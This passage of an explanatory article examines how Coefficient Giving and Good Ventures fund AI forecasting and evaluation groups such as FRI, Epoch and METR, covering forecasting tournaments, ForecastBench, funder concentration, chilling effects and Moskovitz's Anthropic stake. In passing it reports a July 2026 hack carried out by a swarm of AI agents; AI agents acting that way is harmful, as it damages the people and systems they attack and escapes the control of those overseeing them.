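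FRI found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their views of the distant future, so it could not use that accuracy to tell whose views to trust, as it had hoped. The surprises about AI give superforecasters a reason to expect powerful AI sooner. But their answers to the survey question about AI that can replace human labor suggest that this would raise their estimate of extinction risk to around 1%, still well below the experts' figure. More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%.

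### The expert panel

The tournament recorded opinion at one moment, just before ChatGPT came out. FRI's next large project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveys the same group of people repeatedly. It launched in November 2025 with 339 experts, along with about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Open Philanthropy recommended the $1.07 million grant to set up the expert panel. The panelists answer new questions roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the aim as mapping what each group believes about AI and why.

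The panel is broader than the 2022 group of AI experts. Of the 277 experts who answered the second set of questions, 97 worked at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). A median for "AI experts" on this panel therefore mostly reflects people who don't build AI systems. One question in that set was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics.

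The experts in FRI's studies expect AI to have large effects on society. But Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, wrote in 2026 that he was surprised how few of them expected the transformation that leaders of AI companies talk about. He saw this as a problem for the research because a fair test of the two views requires enough forecasters on each side. He planned to recruit more people who expect rapid change.

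In the eighth round, FRI asked about AI timelines and repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's overall impact on society. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) was its first report on how the panel's answers to the repeated question had changed. Asking the same people again is a better way to track changes in opinion than comparing separate surveys, where a change in the median may only mean that different people answered.

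The ninth round, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, again covered the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. It also covered cybercrime, the decline of democracy and when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model.

The tenth round covered AI's potential benefits. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reported that panelists expected rapid AI progress to lead to over a million fewer deaths from diseases that are currently impossible to eradicate and a 10-year rise in life expectancy. These forecasts are conditional, so they don't show how likely the panelists thought rapid progress was, and they can't be scored if it doesn't happen.

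### ForecastBench: AI models as forecasters

Panels are slow and expensive, but an AI model can answer thousands of questions at little cost. FRI built ForecastBench to measure how accurate those answers are. Its questions cover events that haven't happened yet, so the outcomes can't be in a model's training data. Models released at different times answer different questions, so FRI adjusts their Brier scores for difficulty.

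GPT-4, released in March 2023, had an adjusted score of 0.131. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, had 0.101, an improvement of nearly a quarter. In 2026, Rosenberg wrote that AI could catch up with the best human forecasters within roughly a year if the trend continued.

Superforecasters and Good Judgment, the company that sells their predictions, have a stake in that question. In February 2026, FRI published a survey on when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench. Good Judgment responded with *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, objecting that FRI's blog post made superforecasters sound more "bullish" about AI than the full report did. The company argues that the best forecasts will come from superforecasters working with AI.

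Even if AI wins on ForecastBench, it may not be good at forecasting the arrival of powerful AI or its dangers. Researchers can test a model on thousands of questions that resolve within months, but the 2022 tournament gave little reason to assume that skill on such questions carries over to questions about the distant future.

### The dispute over usefulness

Marcus Abramovitch, who wrote the 2026 essay against forecasting grants, argues that the money has not led to demonstrably better decisions, though he doesn't deny that some people forecast well. The awards to Metaculus and FRI listed above make up about $30 million of his estimate of nearly $100 million. Other money went to software, smaller forecasting groups and prediction markets.

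He compared forecasting with other causes that the same donors support. Charities can point to hens out of cages and malaria deaths prevented, and AI policy groups can point to laws, but he argued that forecasting is a tool without a clear problem to solve. In his view, a donor may reasonably take a risk on such a tool but should stop if the big payoff never comes. He suspected the grants continued because forecasting is a fun, competitive hobby in the movement. He also argued that if forecasts were valuable, funders would spend more on answers to important questions and less on platforms.

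Abramovitch was once the top player on Manifold and had made a five-figure sum on other prediction markets, so he would gain status if people valued forecasting more. He also works at Mechanize, the automation company founded by former Epoch researchers. Mechanize could lose business if evidence about AI risk led to restrictions, although his argument doesn't depend on that.

Rosenberg's interest is more direct, since he co-founded and runs an organization that depends on these grants. He replied that FRI had informed AI companies' policies on when more capable models need stronger safeguards, advised senior American national security officials, and done research that Coefficient Giving commissioned for its own grantmaking. He said confidentiality prevented him from giving most of the details.

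Rosenberg's clearest public example of forecasts influencing a decision concerns Open Philanthropy. The forecasts in the 2022 tournament suggested that AI models would soon get top scores on most existing benchmarks. People who disagreed about AI's dangers mostly agreed about those scores, so better results on the old tests would do little to settle their disagreement. Rosenberg said he had been told that this helped persuade Open Philanthropy to invite proposals for better benchmarks, and that its public call cited the tournament. The forecasters had underestimated how quickly scores would rise, but for this decision it was enough that they had predicted the rise.

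Forecasts did affect a decision in this case, but the case is a small one, and FRI's own funder made the decision. Open Philanthropy paid for work on ForecastBench through a call for benchmarks of AI agents, and its *Metaculus — Forecasting Tournaments* came from a call with the same description. If Rosenberg meant that call, FRI's research helped create a program that then gave money to FRI.

Rosenberg conceded that he had been underwhelmed by how well both experts and superforecasters predicted AI progress, and thought it would be much more useful if FRI could identify the people worth trusting. He also wrote that forecasts work best alongside detailed research, which often doesn't exist, and that he was unsure whether the field would have enough impact.

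He thought the fair comparison was with Epoch, Our World in Data and policy think tanks, whose effects are also hard to trace. That is reasonable for public information, since nobody can count the decisions a good chart has improved. But it doesn't fully answer Abramovitch. FRI says it advises particular decision-makers, and someone could compare what they planned before a forecast with what they did afterwards.

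One critic in the discussion thought superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk were absurdly low, and worried that advice based on them could make AI companies' safety policies worse. Rosenberg answered that FRI's work in this area had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which experts and superforecasters largely agree. That agreement makes it less important which group a company listens to, but both groups can be wrong, as they were when they underestimated AI progress.

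FRI has shown its confidential cases mainly to its funders and let them judge the cases' value. Coefficient Giving may therefore have better evidence for these grants than the public does, but outsiders have to trust its judgment.

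## Whether the funder shapes the evidence

Nobody has shown that Moskovitz, Tuna or their advisers told Epoch AI, Metaculus or the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) what to conclude. But donors can influence research in other ways. They can decide which groups exist and which questions those groups study, and they can make researchers wary of criticizing their funders. Donors can also have a financial interest in the answers, the charge that drew the most attention in 2026.

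### Deciding which groups exist

The funder and its critics mostly agree that the money is too concentrated. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures provide "a concentrated share" of philanthropic money for AI safety, and invites other donors to correct the two funders' blind spots. As an example, it describes how staff were slow to act on the view that advances in AI had made technical safety research more valuable, and were glad that a smaller fund was already paying for some of it.

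The table gives rough estimates, based on public figures from mid-2026, of what the largest funders spend on AI safety.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
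| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 75% of the 2025 total in the table and 57% of the 2026 total. The 2026 share depends on projections and would be higher if Longview and the OpenAI Foundation spent much less than expected. Other funders also have financial ties to AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Jaan Tallinn, who pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was an early investor in Anthropic.

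Whether anyone else could become a group's main funder if the current one left, the question Lewars (2026) asks in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, may be a better test than the number of funders. Epoch would probably fail it, since Coefficient Giving provided about 96% of the donations for which Epoch discloses an amount. Coefficient Giving reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source. Epoch would need to raise about as much from other donors as it gets from Coefficient Giving to bring Coefficient Giving's share down to even half.

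The funder's best reply is that the groups that depend on its money often would not exist without it. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, made this point to Smith about Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to analyze a July 2026 hack by a swarm of AI agents. Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and Berger said that such infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". The same is probably true of much of Epoch's work, because few companies would pay for data that everyone can use for free.

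This is a good defense of the grants, but it also partly supports the charge that the funder shapes the evidence. If a group exists because one funder chose it, then some groups the funder passed over don't exist, and the research they would have done is missing.

More donors may not solve the problem. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars but depend on a tiny number of advisers to find and vet projects. If they all take the same advice, a few people will still decide what gets funded. Lewars concedes that new foundations might also hire people with the same views. He acknowledges that he has an interest in persuading donors to look beyond Coefficient Giving, because he runs a firm that advises them.

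### Deciding which questions they study

Most of Epoch's money and FRI's largest award were general support, which formally leaves both groups a lot of freedom. But the funder's publicly stated purposes for its largest grants to FRI and Metaculus emphasized extreme risks, and its interest in catastrophe has clearly influenced what these groups study.

Coefficient Giving sometimes chooses a topic before any researcher has proposed it. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* explains that most of the work the funder would like to see has no significant project behind it, mainly because funders don't receive promising applications. Coefficient Giving lists the gaps and looks for people to fill them. Government research agencies also publish lists of what they want, and researchers can still give them unwelcome answers. But a scientist who dislikes one agency's list can often apply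 to another, while someone who wants to study AI timelines has fewer funders to choose from.

The funder also decides which findings to publicize. In its 2025 appeal to donors, it cited a survey in which specialists and superforecasters estimated that AI as good as top virologists at certain troubleshooting tasks would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic fivefold. It also presented Epoch's data as an example of what philanthropy can achieve. It did not mention that superforecasters had put the risk of human extinction from AI this century below half a percent. Nobody should expect a fundraising appeal to be balanced, but a donor who knew the research only from this appeal would think forecasters were more alarmed than they are.

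### Making grantees wary of criticism

Oliver Habryka has made the most detailed case that the field depends too heavily on Good Ventures. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the discussion site LessWrong. He argued that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around 2023 or early 2024, and that this limited what Open Philanthropy's staff could recommend. According to Habryka, staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, so a project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation.

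In late 2024 Habryka estimated that Good Ventures made at least 95% of the donations that Open Philanthropy influenced. His best guess was that publicly criticizing Moskovitz or Good Ventures could seriously hurt a group's chance of getting a grant, and that criticizing Open Philanthropy mattered much less. He also expected staff to misjudge projects on which Good Ventures had strong opinions, because it is hard to keep disagreeing with the main donor.

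Habryka has a grievance, since Open Philanthropy cut funding for all of Lightcone's programs except LessWrong. Muehlhauser replied that the 95% figure was wrong, including for his own team. The public numbers support him. Other donors gave more than $100 million on Open Philanthropy's advice in 2024, which is about 14% of the total if Good Ventures gave $600 million, the figure Habryka used. Habryka would exclude grants that those donors would have made anyway, but nobody can measure how many there were. Even if Good Ventures provided 86% of the money, its preferences would still matter a great deal.

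Muehlhauser also wrote that the funder had supported hundreds of people who disagreed with it about fundamental premises, including whether AI poses a catastrophic risk. He said that several grantees regularly criticized leading AI companies and that he wished this happened more often. When readers doubted that, he posted a colleague's list of examples. This is good evidence that grantees can disagree with the funder about AI, but it doesn't show that they can safely criticize the donor. Habryka had already accepted that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with its critics, but he was worried about Good Ventures.

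Moskovitz addressed that worry in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, after Good Ventures decided in 2024 to stop funding several areas that made up less than 5% of its yearly grants. Readers identified invertebrate welfare and the moral status of digital minds among these areas, but not AI forecasting. Moskovitz wrote that he wanted "agency over our grants". He denied that he was only protecting his reputation, and said he felt responsible for what his money paid for and no longer wanted to discover that he had funded a platform for somebody he loathed.

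He also wrote that he "did not want to create a GVF hegemony" (GVF is the Good Ventures Foundation). He thought his power came from the lack of other donors, and he hoped that new ones would make Open Philanthropy more independent of him. He said he would be happy to leave its board or enlarge it so that his vote counted for less. He did not suggest giving up control of his own money, so his offer would help a grantee only if another donor wanted to pay for the same work.

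Habryka told Moskovitz that people were afraid to speak freely. Moskovitz accepted that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", and said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it. He did not work in Open Philanthropy's office and was relying on Habryka's account, so his statement doesn't independently confirm how large the effect was.

Lewars has sat in organizations' strategy meetings where people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He doesn't name the organizations, and no similar account has come out about Epoch, Metaculus or FRI. Most of their findings have nothing to do with Moskovitz, so they have few occasions to offend him. Fear of offending him would be more likely to affect a report on whether his grants had worked.

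### The Anthropic stake

Moskovitz was one of the first investors in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and was a nonvoting observer on its board. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling it. Their spokesman confirmed the transfer to the New York Times but declined to name the nonprofit, according to the article that Jacobine (2026) reposted as *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

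Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). It was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading but had fallen toward $1 trillion by November 28 (Nolan 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). The couple's former stake is worth billions.

Moskovitz told the Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. A slowdown could reduce the value of their stake, so his statement is evidence against the idea that the investment keeps him quiet. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to pace itself, so Moskovitz was not taking a position that the company opposed.

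The transfer removed the couple's personal profit but left the nonprofit with an interest in Anthropic's success, because it can give away more if the shares rise. Under Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, grant investigators must list relationships and financial interests that could affect their work, and the legal team can ask for an independent reviewer or take an investigator off a grant. Staff may not trade shares on a restricted list. These rules cover the people who usually make grant decisions, but the policy's public summary doesn't mention what the main donor or his foundation owns.

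### Whether scrutiny depends on AI company valuations

In September, Kevin Bass (2026), a writer on the social network X, accused the nonprofit METR of being "on Anthropic's payroll" because of Moskovitz's stake in the company. Bass was replying to Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators, such as METR, inside AI companies. He said that Moskovitz had put Anthropic stock into Good Ventures, where it had grown from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later and now made up most of the portfolio. He said Good Ventures paid for most of the organizations around METR, so METR needed Anthropic to survive. He added that the same money paid for journalism about the dangers of AI, which created demand for more evaluators.

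The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported in *Anthropic大瓜被扒出* (2026) that nearly six million people had viewed the post within days and that the AI researcher Yann LeCun had shared it.

A more careful version of the argument doesn't require anyone to be corrupt. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) argued that independent scrutiny of leading AI companies was becoming "a derivative" of their valuations. A foundation that pays for much of the scrutiny may own shares in one of the companies, and many of the expected new donors work at that company. Researchers' budgets would then rise and fall with its share price. Researchers who published a finding that badly damaged the industry would also reduce their own future income, and they could work this out without a donor telling them.

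Bass may be right that Good Ventures holds the Anthropic stock, but the couple's spokesman has not confirmed it. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists total assets of $7.94 billion in June 2024, before the transfer. If those assets kept their value and the foundation received a stake that grew to $7.7 billion, Anthropic would make up about 49% of the total. Anthropic could therefore be "most of the portfolio," but these figures don't establish it.

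The claim that the field would collapse without Anthropic is weaker. The foundation paid out about $377 million in the year to June 2024, and at that rate the assets it already had would last about 21 years. They would last only about four years at $2 billion a year, the amount Coefficient Giving was on track to give in 2026 from all its donors. A crash in Anthropic's shares would probably force cuts, but the foundation could still make grants.

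METR's financial connection to the company is also less direct than Bass suggests. METR told Transformer, for *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, found better grounds for concern. METR accepts free use of AI models for its research, has staff with strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and received $10 million from a program that Coefficient Giving had funded at RAND, a research organization. Gyges suspected that this money was always meant for METR but could not prove it.

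Even if every dollar could be traced to Anthropic shares, Anthropic would not be paying METR. A company that pays an evaluator directly can stop if it dislikes a report, but it can't prevent a foundation from selling shares the foundation already owns and giving the evaluator the money. Anthropic does have a direct arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic would pay Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and that Anthropic itself thought pooled or government funding would be better.

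Bass focused on METR, but the funding concern applies more directly to Epoch. Epoch gets most of its disclosed donations through Coefficient Giving, does paid work for AI companies and owns some AI shares. Timing limits how much Moskovitz's stake could have affected past work. By Bass's figures, the stake was worth about $500 million in early 2025, or about 6% of Good Ventures' assets if it went to that foundation. By then, FRI had finished its large tournament more than two years earlier, and Epoch had already received several of its grants.

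Stan's argument is more worrying for the future. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which Pollard valued at $112 billion at the flotation price, and many employees can't sell most of theirs until spring 2027. Berger told Smith that his own organization is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Neither he nor Moskovitz appears to have published a detailed reply to Bass.

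People who work on AI safety attack Anthropic in public. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day it went public. This shows that the field as a whole is not afraid of the company, though it would be stronger evidence if the critics depended on Coefficient Giving for their salaries.

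### What biased evidence would look like

Critics have accused Coefficient Giving of two motives that would push the evidence in different directions. Bass thinks its money amplifies fears about AI, and a donor who wanted to do that would prefer findings that AI is advancing quickly and will probably be catastrophic. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused it of refusing to fund her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A donor who wanted to protect Anthropic would prefer findings that Claude is excellent and safe.

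The published findings don't consistently fit either motive. The superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk don't help a donor who wants to spread alarm. FRI's finding that forecasters had underestimated AI progress fits the funder's concerns better, but it was embarrassing for a group that promotes forecasting. Epoch's results for Anthropic are mixed, as one would expect from honest measurement. A Claude model did worse than OpenAI's on Epoch's AI research test, but a newer Claude model has the highest score on Epoch's capability measure.

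The FrontierMath dispute, Epoch's most serious known lapse in independence, arose from a contract with OpenAI and had little to do with the philanthropic grants.

These unwelcome findings are good evidence against direct control, since a donor who vetoed results would have had obvious reasons to stop some of them. They are much weaker evidence against selection bias in which studies get funded. Suppose there are 20 possible studies of AI, of which ten would give worrying answers and ten reassuring ones. A donor who cares about danger pays for eight of the worrying studies and two of the reassuring ones. Even if all the researchers are honest and all the results are published, 80% of the studies the public reads are worrying, although the true proportion is half. The two reassuring studies show that the donor allows unwelcome answers, but the public still gets the wrong overall picture.

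This can happen even if the donor doesn't know the answers in advance. A study of how AI could help someone make a pathogen is more likely to produce a worrying number than a study of how AI could speed up vaccine development, regardless of who runs the studies. FRI has asked its expert panel about both catastrophe and benefits, which reduces the problem within that project.

Nvidia's sales figures gave a rough test of Epoch's chip estimates, and anyone can compare a forecast for 2025 with what happened. Estimates of extinction risk by 2100 can't be checked this way, so they depend more on who took part and how the organizers asked the questions. A funder with different views could pay another group to put the same questions to different experts. Coefficient Giving could also publish a summary of the measurement and forecasting proposals it turned down, and Good Ventures could state whether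 it holds the Anthropic shares.
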